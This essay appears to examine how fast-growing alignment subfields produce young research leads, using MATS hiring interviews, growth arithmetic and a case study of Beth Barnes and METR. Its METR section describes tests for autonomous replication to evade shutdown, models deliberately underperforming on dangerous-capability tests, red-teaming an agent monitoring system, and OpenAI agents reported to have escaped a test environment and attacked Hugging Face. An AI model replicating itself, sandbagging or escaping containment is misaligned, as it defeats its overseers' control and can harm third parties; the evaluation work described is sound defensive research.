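# New Subfields and Early Research Leadership in AI Alignment

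## What research leads do and why alignment has few of them

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, which also covers deliberate misuse, computer security and some policy work. Most counts of people and jobs cover AI safety as a whole, so figures for alignment alone are scarce.

Alignment research divides into subfields, each with its own questions, methods and recognised first papers. Several of the busiest are only a few years old. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. AI control research looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is misaligned. Other researchers study misaligned traits by deliberately adding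 them to models, which are then called model organisms.

Several people who lead teams in these subfields started leading them within a few years of beginning alignment work. How common this is, and whether it would continue if no new subfields opened, depends partly on what a research lead does and how few people can do it.

### Leads and contributors

*AI safety technical research*, an 80,000 Hours careers guide that dates partly from 2022 and 2023, describes a research lead as someone who proposes projects, manages a team and sets its direction, and a contributor as someone who concentrates on carrying out the research. Stricter definitions make careers easier to compare. Here, a research lead is someone who chooses research questions and directs at least two other people's work on them. A contributor is a researcher or engineer who mainly carries out projects within a direction that a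 lead has set. An agenda is a connected set of questions that a team pursues for a year or more.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model behaves worse when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it. The lead decides whether the question is worth six months of work, what result would answer it and when to give up. Contributors build the test environment, run the model through it and analyse the output. Leads therefore program less than contributors and rely more on research taste. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, describes research taste as the ability to pick promising directions, scope projects and set priorities without constant guidance.

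Job titles don't reliably show who leads research and who contributes to it. A research scientist may direct nobody, and 80,000 Hours notes that the boundary between the roles has blurred at some large companies. Alignment researchers also work for several kinds of employer. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which all have alignment or safety teams. In universities, professors lead and graduate students do much of the work. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, start-ups, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute employ researchers directly. Most jobs are in empirical research, which means running experiments on existing models. Theoretical research, which is closer to mathematics, has fewer jobs, especially for contributors.

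### Two routes to a team

The usual route to becoming a research lead is a doctorate. Applicants to strong machine-learning programmes typically need publications and references, which can take a year or two to get as a research assistant. The doctorate takes another four to six years, so a researcher may spend five to eight years in research before a postdoctoral or industry post, and usually leads a team only later. 80,000 Hours reports that the vast majority of research leads have a PhD, and says the degree helps beyond the credential because it is mostly practice in setting and pursuing one's own agenda. Contributors can also become leads without a doctorate.

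Fellowships offer a shorter period of supervised research. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page describes a main programme of 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research, with at least an hour a week with a mentor and, for most fellows, a weekly meeting with a research manager. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts about 80% of those who applied got one. Someone who completes both will have done roughly 9 to 15 months of supervised alignment research.

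Fellows get different amounts of practice at leading, depending on their mentor. In the stream that Anthropic researchers run, mentors pitch projects, fellows spend about a week trying them out, and the mentor who pitched a project makes the main decisions about it. In a cybersecurity stream, fellows are assigned a direction and choose the tactics. One biosecurity mentor lets fellows scope their own project, subject to agreement. So most fellows start out as contributors and gain freedom over time.

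MATS fellows vary in experience. In its call for the winter 2027 cohort, MATS (2026) welcomed technical researchers with no machine-learning experience. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd said the median fellow was 27, about 20% had no bachelor's degree, and about 15% already had a doctorate. He added that fellows with earlier research experience do much better on average. According to MATS, 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field, but this figure does not show how many lead research.

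### What employers told MATS

MATS has twice interviewed employers about whom they want to hire, and it describes three archetypes of researcher. Connectors start new lines of empirical work by linking theoretical arguments about AI risk to experiments. Iterators advance an existing line through quick, well-chosen experiments. Amplifiers make other people more productive, as managers, project managers or communicators.

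These are styles of work, and they don't correspond exactly to the roles of lead and contributor. On The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd gave Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control, and Paul Christiano as examples of connectors, and both founded organisations. But the iterators Kidd named included Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also direct other people's research. An amplifier who manages staff but leaves the research questions to someone else is not a research lead in the sense above.

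In the first round, in the winter and spring of 2024, MATS held 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting 30 minutes to two hours, with senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and policy experts. Frontier labs and nonprofits with fewer than ten staff mostly wanted iterators, while organisations of 10 to 30 people prioritised amplifiers. Few wanted connectors, partly because a small organisation has usually formed around one connector's idea already. Kidd added that anyone good at the role is well known and already has a job, often as the head of an organisation.

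The interviewers set out to check the common claim that a lack of research leadership holds the field back. They found it partly true, mainly for mid-sized organisations, and even there people skills often mattered more than research vision. The design limits what one can conclude about connectors, however, because MATS asked existing organisations about their vacancies and deliberately said little about founding new organisations. One reader objected that this was a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Organisations may want to hire few connectors even if the field has a large need for new agendas.

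In the second round, in the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS conducted 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders at frontier labs, nonprofits, companies, think tanks and government bodies. Employers still wanted iterators most, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily work of running experiments.

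It is tempting to read the two rounds as a trend, and I think that would be too strong.

The 2024 answers were about current vacancies, while the later ones were a forecast from a different and smaller group. Teichman described the result as a synthesis of impressions and gave no tallies. A few weeks later, Kidd forecast that amplifiers would be the most sought after within a year or two. MATS has not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up.

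### Why money does not remove the shortage

Interviewees in the 2025 round attributed much of their difficulty in hiring to a shortage of senior people who could supervise. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors well, and a grant does not give that researcher more time.

For example, if a lead has ten hours a week for supervision, and a newcomer needs three of them while an independent researcher needs one, the lead can take on three newcomers or ten independent researchers. Money for twenty salaries wouldn't change that. The employer would then turn away a newcomer who would have done useful work, because the same hours would support three independent researchers. On The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said employers ask whether a candidate is "good enough to warrant the extra management overhead" and whether they could soon manage others. Kidd also mentioned one person on Anthropic's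 alignment science team with 18 direct reports. At an hour a week each, the minimum MATS sets for its mentors, they would take up nearly half of a 40-hour week.

Scarce supervision also affects how employers judge candidates. A bad hire uses up supervision time that they cannot replace, so they rely more on the opinion of a trusted colleague who has worked with the candidate than on credentials, interviews or even publications. Fellowships help by giving mentors months to watch someone work. Yet some employers told MATS that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision, a difference that matters when choosing future leads. Scarce supervision does not explain every limit on hiring, since some larger organisations had people free to supervise but could not hire because of internal limits on headcount.

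Meanwhile the supply of juniors keeps growing. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that applications for MATS fellowships were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers working in the field was growing only 1.25-fold. At those rates, applicants would increase nearly sixfold in three years and researchers would about double. On the podcast, Kidd gave a lower range for applications, 1.4 to 1.7. Kidd runs a training programme and acknowledges the conflict of interest in arguing that the field should value founders and field-builders more.

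*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of roughly three years of published material on hiring, also finds many juniors and too few seniors. It expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical fellowships in 2026. As its author points out, the review draws heavily on MATS and Kidd, so its agreement with MATS is weaker evidence than it looks. The author found only anecdotes about leaders specifically. A researcher may take over an organisation out of duty when nobody else can be found, and the shortage is then hard to see from outside.

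### How many people work in the field

The most detailed public count, from September 2025, covers 68 active technical AI safety organisations with about 620 full-time equivalent staff. Another 500 or so worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical matters. The same analyst estimated that there were about 300 technical full-time equivalents in 2022. A curve fitted to the years from 2010 gives annual growth of 24% in the number of technical organisations and 21% in their staff. Single teams can grow far faster. Kidd estimated that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year.

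The headcounts are intuitive guesses that the analyst made for each organisation after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. They leave out people who do safety research at organisations that don't describe themselves as doing it. The model also counts every organisation at its present size from the year it was founded, so Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers appear in the data from 2010. This inflates the counts for the early years, so true growth was probably faster than 21%.

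The rows add up to about 120 people in interpretability, 100 in evaluations and 11 in AI control. The evaluations figure is fairly easy to interpret because it covers three specialised organisations, the AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research. The other figures are less reliable because each organisation gets a single category. All 40 people counted at Anthropic fall under interpretability, although the company also works on control and on model organisms, which have no category.

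The alignment field is much smaller under a narrower definition. *PSA*, a forum post from June 2026, argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, and classed capability evaluations and control as indirect work. A commenter replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment research, counting incremental work on current models, and suggested that developing model organisms might be the best way to contribute. Whether someone leads "alignment research" can therefore depend on which definition is used.

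### Three clocks

Measuring experience takes as much care as counting people. Experience before a first lead role can be measured as years since the person's first alignment work, years in the subfield, or years of research of any kind.

A hypothetical researcher starts a doctorate in neuroscience in September 2016 and later does research in industry. In September 2022 she joins an alignment fellowship and works on making models robust to hostile inputs. Two years later she moves to sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features. In September 2025 she starts choosing the research questions for a team of three.

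| Clock | Starts | Reading at first lead role | Reaches three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since first alignment work | September 2022 | 3 years | September 2025 |
| In the subfield | September 2024 | 1 year | September 2027 |
| Research of any kind | September 2016 | 9 years | September 2019 |

"Three years' experience" accurately describes her in 2019, when she is a doctoral student who has never worked on alignment; in 2025, when she becomes a lead; and in 2027, when she has led a team for two years. It would be accurate to write in a profile that she took charge after three years, but a reader could easily conclude that she had been new to research.

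The subfield clock can never show more than the age of the subfield. If the first recognised paper appeared eighteen months ago, everyone who leads a team there has at most eighteen months on that clock, including a professor with twenty years of research experience. A low reading is evidence about a person only when others in the same subfield had the chance to accumulate more time.

The dates are also uncertain. Public profiles usually show when someone started a job, but seldom when they began directing other people, so the date an organisation was founded or a team was announced often has to serve as the end point. This can make the measured interval wrong by several months, which matters much more when the interval is one year than when it is nine.

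## How a field's growth rate affects the time to seniority

Neel Nanda was leading a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind within about four years of entering the subfield. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that achieving so much so early was mostly luck, and that part of the luck was timing. Nanda said that someone who joins a fast-growing field "can become one of the most experienced people extremely fast", for reasons that have little to do with how good they are.

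Much of this is arithmetic. Growth changes how a newcomer ranks against colleagues, and it also changes how many lead posts open up.

### Rank

A field that has doubled every year and now has 800 people had 400 a year ago, 200 two years ago and 100 three years ago. If everyone arrives without experience and nobody leaves, those 100 are the only people with at least three years in the field, and they make up an eighth of it.

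A field's growth factor, G, is its headcount at the end of a year divided by its headcount at the start, so G is 2 if the field doubles and 1.25 if it grows by 25%. If G is the same every year, the field's headcount t years ago was 1/Gᵗ of what it is now. The share of people with at least t years' experience is therefore also 1/Gᵗ.

Setting that share to one tenth shows that someone needs ln(10)/ln(G) years to join the most experienced tenth, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is about 10.3 years if the field grows 25% a year, 3.3 years if it doubles each year and 2.1 years if it triples. Estimates for AI safety research as a whole are close to 25%, and at that rate four years' experience would only put someone in the top 41%. So Nanda's remark applies to the parts of the field that grow much faster than the average.

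Faster growth makes researchers senior sooner, but it doesn't make them more skilled. Someone who has worked in a field for three years is among its most experienced eighth if the field doubles every year, but near the middle if it grows by 25% a year.

The twentieth person to join a subfield stays its twentieth most experienced member as long as nobody leaves. That rank is in the middle when the subfield has 40 people and in the top tenth when it has 200, solely because more people have joined. So it matters that the field is small at the start as well as fast-growing. Nanda described interpretability at the time as exciting but tiny.

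### Lead posts

A high-ranking researcher can become a research lead only if someone needs another lead, and the number of lead posts depends on how many contributors each lead directs.

Suppose a field grows by a factor of G each year and the number of contributors per lead stays fixed at s. The number of leads then also grows by a factor of G, which creates G − 1 new lead posts a year for each existing lead. There are s contributors per existing lead who might want those posts, so each year there are (G − 1)/s new lead posts per contributor.

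For example, a field of 48 people might have 8 leads and 40 contributors, so s is 5. If the field doubles in a year, it needs 16 leads, and the 8 new posts are enough for 20% of the original contributors. If it grows by 25%, it needs 10 leads, and the 2 new posts are enough for 5% of them.

These odds are much lower on large teams. One person at Anthropic has 18 reports, and Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that people at OpenAI manage 10 to 20 others each. With 18 contributors per lead, even a team that triples in a year creates lead positions for only about 11% of its existing contributors.

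| Growth in a year | Years to reach the most experienced tenth | New lead posts per contributor, at 5 contributors per lead | New lead posts per contributor, at 18 contributors per lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (G = 1.25) | 10.3 | 5% | 1.4% |
| Doubling (G = 2) | 3.3 | 20% | 5.6% |
| Tripling (G = 3) | 2.1 | 40% | 11% |

However, a person with 18 reports isn't always the group's only lead. If three of the 18 choose research questions and direct small teams of their own, they are leads too, and the true ratio is lower than the 18 to 1 on the organisation chart.

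How long an individual waits depends on how employers fill the posts. Under strict seniority, the leads are always the most experienced people in the field, and they make up one person in every s + 1. The wait is then ln(s + 1)/ln(G) years. With five contributors per lead, that is 2.6 years in a field that doubles each year and 8 years in one that grows by 25%. In a field that triples each year and has 18 contributors per lead, the wait is 2.7 years, nearly the same as in the doubling field. A contributor's odds of becoming a lead are lower in the tripling field (11% against 20%), but most of its contributors have only just arrived and are therefore the last in line for promotion.

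Suppose employers ignore seniority and choose leads by lottery. After the field of 48 doubles, with all the new leads promoted from within, it has 80 contributors, 48 of whom joined in the past year. A lottery for the next lead posts would therefore give 60% of them to people with a year's experience or less. After 25% growth the figure would be 24%, because only 12 of the 50 contributors would be new. One would therefore expect a fast-growing field to have leads with little experience even if employers had no preference for newcomers.

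### Where the formulas go wrong

Demographers have used this kind of calculation for decades. *Fixed regime of mortality and fertility*, a work on populations with constant birth and death rates, notes that the rate of increase and a life table are enough to calculate the average time to promotion in an organisation with some seniority. But a country's workforce is large and its birth rate changes slowly, while a research subfield may have 30 people and triple in one year because a company decided to hire.

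The fixed ratio of contributors to leads is probably the weakest assumption. A team of 48 that doubles in size can keep its 8 leads and give each of them 11 contributors, without creating any new lead posts. An organisation may do this if it can't find people it trusts to supervise, and Kidd's account of flat teams suggests that some have. Since employers already look for hires who could soon manage others, the unfilled need for leads may be larger than the number of posts.

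People who stay in a field become senior sooner when others leave. If a tenth of the people leave each year regardless of experience, and hiring still keeps net growth at 25%, the time to reach the most experienced tenth falls from 10.3 years to 7. Departing leads also leave vacancies. If one of the 8 leads in the example leaves during a year of 25% growth, there are 3 posts to fill instead of 2. *Individual mobility, population growth and labor force participation* (Cantrell and Clark, 1982) found the same two forces in national workforces. Slower population growth hurts people's prospects of promotion, while earlier exits by older men partly make up for it by speeding up movement through the hierarchy. Nanda's post opened because the previous lead had stepped down, so growth explains Nanda's rank in the field better than it explains the opening.

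Experienced people from other fields have the opposite effect. The formula for rank treats every arrival as a beginner, which is accurate for experience in the subfield but often badly wrong for research experience overall. Suppose 6 of the 48 people who join in the doubling year have run laboratories in other fields, and they take 6 of the 8 new posts. That leaves 2 posts for the 40 original contributors, enough for 5% of them, as if the field had grown by 25%.

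How soon someone becomes senior depends on when a field grows as well as how much. For example, one field might grow from 100 people to 300 in the first year and 400 in the second, while another grows from 100 to 133 and then to 400. By the end of the second year, someone who joined just before the end of the first would have been there longer than a quarter of the people in the first field, but about two thirds of those in the second. The best time to join is just before a burst of hiring, but bursts are hard to predict. If growth then stops, no new lead posts appear, and the people who joined in the last burst wait behind leads who may be only a year or two ahead of them.

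Employers choose leads for ability as well as tenure. Nanda, for instance, also credited an unusual liking for supervising people. The arithmetic gives the number of posts and the candidates' likely experience, but it doesn't show who will get a post.

### Arriving early

Publication records from other sciences can show whether researchers benefit from entering a field early, but the records mostly measure citations, which are at best a rough guide to who gets to lead a team.

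*The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (Newman, 2008) presents a model in which scientists are more likely to cite a paper the more citations it already has. The first papers on a topic attract citations almost regardless of their content, because there is little else to cite, and those citations then attract more. The model predicts a paper's average citations from its place in the order of publication, x, which runs from 0 for the earliest paper to 1 for the latest. With the values that Newman fitted to papers on the theory of networks, the predicted average is 6.38 × (x^−0.78 − 1), or about 32 citations for a paper a tenth of the way through the sequence and about 5 for one halfway through.

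Newman compared the model with 2,407 network papers from June 1998 to June 2008. The first tenth to be published averaged 101 citations each, the second tenth 26, and the latest tenth 0.08. The last figure is not very informative because the newest papers had had almost no time to collect citations. But the papers in the second tenth appeared only a little later than those in the first and had about a quarter as many citations. The sample somewhat favours this result, because Newman built it from five well-cited early papers and the papers that cited them. Early papers on strange matter, a topic in particle physics, had a similar advantage over a period of 24 years.

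This is the best support in the citation record for Nanda's view that position can matter more than merit, and its link to growth is fairly direct. *Prediction of citation dynamics of individual papers* (2019) attributes the advantage to how few works authors can cite soon after a topic appears, and finds that the average paper in a new field gets extra citations if the field grows faster than the discipline around it. If an AI safety subfield grew by 25% a year, the same rate as AI safety as a whole, its average paper would not get these extra citations.

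In one of Newman's cases, the first papers had no special advantage. Many papers followed the discovery of neural stem cells in adult animals, but citations rose only in proportion to a paper's age. Newman's explanation is that the topic never became a separate field, because the people working on it belonged to a larger community that already studied neural stem cells. The same could be true of an alignment subfield. If its researchers mostly come from an older area and keep citing and hiring from it, people who were senior there stay senior, and newcomers gain little from the new name.

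A late start also does not rule out success. Newman rescored each network paper by how far its citations exceeded the average for papers that appeared around the same time. The most cited paper, with 2,623 citations, was 7.1 standard deviations above the average. A 2006 paper with only 63 citations scored slightly higher, at 7.2. A fair assessment of young research leads would similarly compare them with people who entered the subfield in the same year, not with those who came later.

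A head start also goes only to people who were able to enter the subfield early. *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) paired papers led by men with papers led by women and tested whether the earlier paper tended to get more citations regardless of the lead author's gender. The study attributes the citation gap between men and women in physics to this advantage. If a subfield's early entrants come from a narrow group, such as people who already live near a few laboratories, growth may keep that group ahead for years without anyone intending it.

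### Arriving from elsewhere

A new subfield has no established authorities. Economists have studied a similar situation, in which a field suddenly loses one. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used the text and keywords of articles to define 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

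After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. After five years the increase had offset the fall. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% for long-run citations, but no more that ranked in the bottom quarter.

The stars had seldom blocked entry directly. Only three of the 452 had sat on the main government funding panels in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think it more likely that outsiders didn't want to compete with the stars, and the increase was indeed concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially eminent one. The increase also appeared weaker where the remaining researchers often worked together or where the star's collaborators sat on funding panels, although many of these differences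 were too small to be statistically reliable.

This supports early leadership in one sense. Newcomers to a subfield can do some of its best work when nobody dominates it, and nobody has had time to dominate a subfield that is two years old. But most of the newcomers were established scientists from other areas. Azoulay and colleagues describe them as new to the subfields "though not necessarily novice scientists". Across all of the subfields, only 1.24% of the papers whose authors they could match came from someone publishing for the first time. The data cover only faculty at US medical schools and holders of government grants, so they miss junior researchers who never became either. Even so, the typical newcomer is much more like a professor who moves into alignment after many years of research than like a recent graduate.

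It is also unclear how widely the result applies. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying it outside the life sciences, and expect insiders to take over more often where research needs expensive, specialised equipment. Research on a frontier lab's unreleased models fits that description well, since only people with access can do it, but research on openly available models does not.

In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work tends to have. They found this penalty across fields, career stages, levels of productivity and kinds of funding, and they think adapting to new topics is getting harder. This is consistent with the highly cited work of outsiders who entered after a star's death, because the penalty is an average over everyone who changes topic, while those outsiders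 chose to enter particular subfields when the competition had weakened.

Hill and colleagues also found the penalty in COVID-19 research, a subject that had barely existed before the pandemic drew in researchers from many areas. This suggests that a new subfield doesn't put everyone on an equal footing, even when everyone in it has changed topic. People whose earlier work was close to the new topic should have an advantage, and in alignment they would often come from machine learning. The finding is weaker evidence about people who have no earlier research to move away from.

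*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people who apply to doctoral programmes in a discipline new to them face a penalty at admission, before they have built up the expertise, contacts and reputation that an established scientist gives up by moving. Those who enrol are less likely than other students to graduate and no more likely to publish work of exceptional impact. So the evidence gives little reason to think that young people who switch fields are, on average, exceptional researchers whom selectors overlook.

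A letter of recommendation from someone who publishes in the target discipline seems to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty. The evidence is only suggestive, but employers similarly told MATS that they rely on the opinion of a colleague who has worked with the candidate. A newcomer with a trusted mentor may therefore reach a lead post sooner than expected from the field's growth rate, and one without a mentor may wait much longer.

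## METR and the start of dangerous-capability evaluations

Beth Barnes began leading research on dangerous-capability evaluations in 2022, when the subfield had almost no senior people. Her project grew into METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit with about 35 employees by September 2026. That autumn, Anthropic and then OpenAI agreed to let METR staff work inside their companies. Barnes became a research leader early in her career, but she had already spent three years at OpenAI, and she started the project inside an existing alignment organisation.

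### From a threat to a test

Evaluators start from a threat and work backwards to something they can measure. Barnes described the steps in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024). Evaluators first write down how something very bad might happen, then list what the model would have to do for it to happen. They turn those activities into tasks they can run repeatedly. The tasks are less realistic than the threat, partly because evaluators can't let a model commit real crimes to test whether it can.

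Barnes's team first studied the threat of autonomous replication, in which a model survives on a cloud server, obtains money and computing power, and uses them to make more copies of itself, so that nobody can simply turn it off. This might involve finding criminals who will rent it servers when the government is trying to deny it access. The team could safely run a much more modest task, which was to install a copy of the best available open-source language model on a server.

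The project, then called ARC Evals, described on its old homepage how it ran such a task in a loop. The evaluators gave the model a description of the task and instructions for using a remote server and a web browser, and asked for one action at a time. If the action was safe and legal, they carried it out and sent back the result. Otherwise they simulated the result. If the model tried to email someone, for example, a researcher intercepted the message and wrote the reply.

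A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the evaluators used a poor prompt. The team therefore looked for patterns in where the model got stuck and made small changes to the setup to see whether it would succeed. According to Time's March 2024 profile of the organisation, the team also gave models better tools and extra training on parts of the job, such as searching through large numbers of files. ARC Evals had not yet done that extra training when it wrote its homepage, so its early negative results were weaker evidence of inability than later ones.

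Some evidence suggests that the evaluators weren't missing much. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the team forecast how often the public would get the model to do things the evaluators had thought it couldn't. Barnes told Filan that the number was at the low end of what they expected. That is reassuring about one model, but she also said that nobody had a systematic way to rule out an untried trick that would work much better.

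Scoring a model is difficult because, like a candidate in a job interview, it can be lucky, misread the question or have seen something similar before. An Anthropic research engineer who tried one of METR's harder tasks spent the whole time on an ambitious approach that didn't work and scored nothing. The most realistic test might take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing, so evaluators also use many shorter, cheaper tasks. These reduce the effect of luck but resemble the threat less closely.

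Finally, the evaluators have to judge what the scores rule out. If a model given every advantage still fails at basic steps towards replication, it is unlikely to replicate after release, and a slightly more capable model would probably fail too. If it succeeds, the company needs a different argument for safety, such as security strong enough to contain the model or good evidence that it is aligned. Ordinary benchmarks are usually just sets of questions and answers, and seldom come with this kind of reasoning about what a score would mean.

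### Why the area was open

Models capable enough to make these tests worthwhile were new in 2022. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations before release since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. According to METR, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which then housed Barnes's project, published an account of its tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude on 17 March 2023. The project's first public report followed on 1 August, according to LessWrong's *METR (org)* page. Barnes wrote in *ARC Evals new report* that it set out methods for testing whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges. She was therefore leading the work before her team had published a paper on it.

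Established academics had been slow to fill the gap. Barnes told Filan this was because building good tests is tedious. Someone has to organise people to attempt the tasks and check for all the ways a dataset can be broken, she said, while a researcher who publishes a careless dataset still gets a fair share of the academic credit. Barnes may not be neutral, since she runs an organisation that does this work, but her account would explain why a field with many experienced machine-learning researchers left room for a small new group.

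Focusing on autonomy also made it easier for METR to start. Time reported that METR chose this focus partly because testing for autonomy needs less specialised expertise than testing for biological weapons. Filan suggested that tests of AI research ability have a similar advantage, because the people who understand the subject also know how to get the best out of a model. A team that studies bioweapons has to hire experts in the weapons and experts in AI models, and get them to work together. Anthropic tested for several dangers in-house. In late 2024, Logan Graham ran its Frontier Red Team and Newton Cheng led the team's cybersecurity testing, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*. In areas such as bioweapons and cybersecurity, people from other professions can become leaders without spending years in alignment.

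Governments soon began asking for safety tests. The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies that included testing new models for self-replication. In October 2023 an executive order told the US standards agency to write guidelines for safety tests, and in November the governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit called on developers to test their systems. When Time profiled METR, the organisation was the only safety tester that had partnered with leading AI companies. Its policy director, Chris Painter, warned that "the evals are not ready".

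Like Neel Nanda, Barnes had good timing, but she and her colleagues also helped create the demand for their work. From late 2022, she, ARC's founder Paul Christiano and Hjalmar Wijk discussed what AI companies should commit to doing in response to particular test results. Their ideas contributed to responsible scaling policies, in which a company says which safeguards it will need before it builds or releases more capable models. Anthropic published the first such policy, and Barnes told Filan that the emphasis on clear red lines had come mostly from her group. A company with such a policy needs evaluations to know when it has reached a red line.

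### Barnes's three clocks

Barnes worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources put into it, and used them to forecast progress in deep learning. At OpenAI, according to METR's biography *Beth Barnes*, she helped develop safety targets, studied ways for people to supervise AI systems and tested code-writing models for misalignment before their release. This testing was similar to the work she did next.

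Barnes decided to leave OpenAI in the summer of 2022. She told Time that she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, and that as one of the company's most openly critical employees she would be more effective outside it. That year she started ARC Evals alone, within the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded in 2021. Christiano and Holden Karnofsky advised the project, and Barnes ran it with a small team of employees and contractors, largely separately from ARC's other research.

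Published dates for METR's founding differ. The Indian Express gives 2023, when the staff left ARC. Time and Business Standard give 2022, and METR described 2023 as its "first full year of operation". The research therefore began in 2022, and the group became a separate organisation in 2023. Business Standard says ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and Time says it left and became METR that December.

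| Clock | Starts | Reading when Barnes founded ARC Evals |
|---|---|---|
| Since first alignment work | About 2019, at OpenAI | About 3 years |
| In the subfield | 2022 | Close to 0 |
| Research of any kind | Before OpenAI, at DeepMind | More than 3 years |

These figures stop at the founding, when Barnes was working alone and so was not yet a research lead. She had a team by 2023, so counting until then could add up to a year to each figure. One could also count her time in the subfield from her earlier tests of code models at OpenAI. Neither change would make her a veteran or a beginner. She was 26 when Time profiled her, so she was 24 or 25 when she started the project.

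The near-zero figure mostly reflects how new the subfield was. Her three years at a frontier lab are more informative, because there she had seen how a company tests a model before release and had come to know some of the few people whose cooperation she needed. Having Christiano as host and adviser presumably also helped the project persuade companies to share unreleased models when it had no published results.

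By July 2024 Barnes had become head of research, and a colleague was executive director. By 2026 she was chief executive and Painter was president.

### From 20 people to 35

METR had 20 employees in March 2024, including Barnes. The Indian Express reported 30 in April 2026, and Business Standard reported about 35 that September. METR therefore grew about 25% a year over those two and a half years, the same rate estimated for AI safety research as a whole. It grew faster in roughly its first two years, when it went from one person to 20, more than quadrupling each year.

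The period in which METR's growth alone could make someone senior was therefore short. If nobody had left, 20 of the 35 people there in September 2026 would have joined by March 2024, so someone hired in April 2024 would still be in the less experienced half. Growth of 25% a year also creates few new lead roles. Evaluation teams at other organisations may have grown faster, so an experienced METR employee could still find a lead role at one of them.

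METR has stayed small despite having the money to grow. Business Standard, citing an interview with Business Insider, reported that Barnes had raised substantial funding but was struggling to find enough researchers, and that she said the limit was talent. METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. It has since secured about $71 million in commitments over six months, enough to pay that top salary to about 140 people for a year, or four times its staff, though some of the money will go to other expenses.

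Barnes's statement is partly about whom METR is willing to hire, since an employer can always find more people by lowering its standards. It fits what other employers told MATS about the shortage of people who can supervise. In an older vacancy, for *Head of People*, METR asked for someone who could consistently meet "ambitious staffing goals" and listed CV screening, work tests and interviews among the steps in hiring. Work tests let candidates without a long publication record show their ability.

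Whether entry has become more difficult is less clear. The advertised pay covers a range of jobs and does not show how many years of experience METR expects from a research lead. But the work has probably become more demanding. An early task was to install a language model on a server. By 2024 the team was designing tasks such as improving a model's efficiency as much as a top research engineer could in a day. Barnes told Filan that such tasks are harder to build and check because few people can attempt them. METR has also recruited people with long experience in the field, such as the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. As models improve, evaluators need to know more to tell a model's real limitations from flaws in the test.

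### Evaluators inside the companies

In an interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Barnes argued that companies had overemphasized testing just before release. By then a company has already spent heavily on the model, its employees may be using it, and someone could steal it. She wanted evaluators to examine the most capable existing models before a company committed to training a larger one. She also suggested that pre-release tests could do harm if they delayed release, because a company can withdraw a released model, while outsiders may know nothing about one it keeps internal.

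She also pointed out that a model that reasons at length before answering might recognise a test of dangerous capabilities and deliberately do badly. Outside evaluators who cannot see the reasoning could not distinguish this from real inability. Barnes did not think this was likely for the models of the time, but such tests are of little use if they would miss the most dangerous case.

In 2026 METR's staff gained more access to AI companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave them access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. In March METR reported that, in a separate project, one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in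 July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often unreliable.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The six-person team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto the findings but can require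 narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing a risk report's section on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

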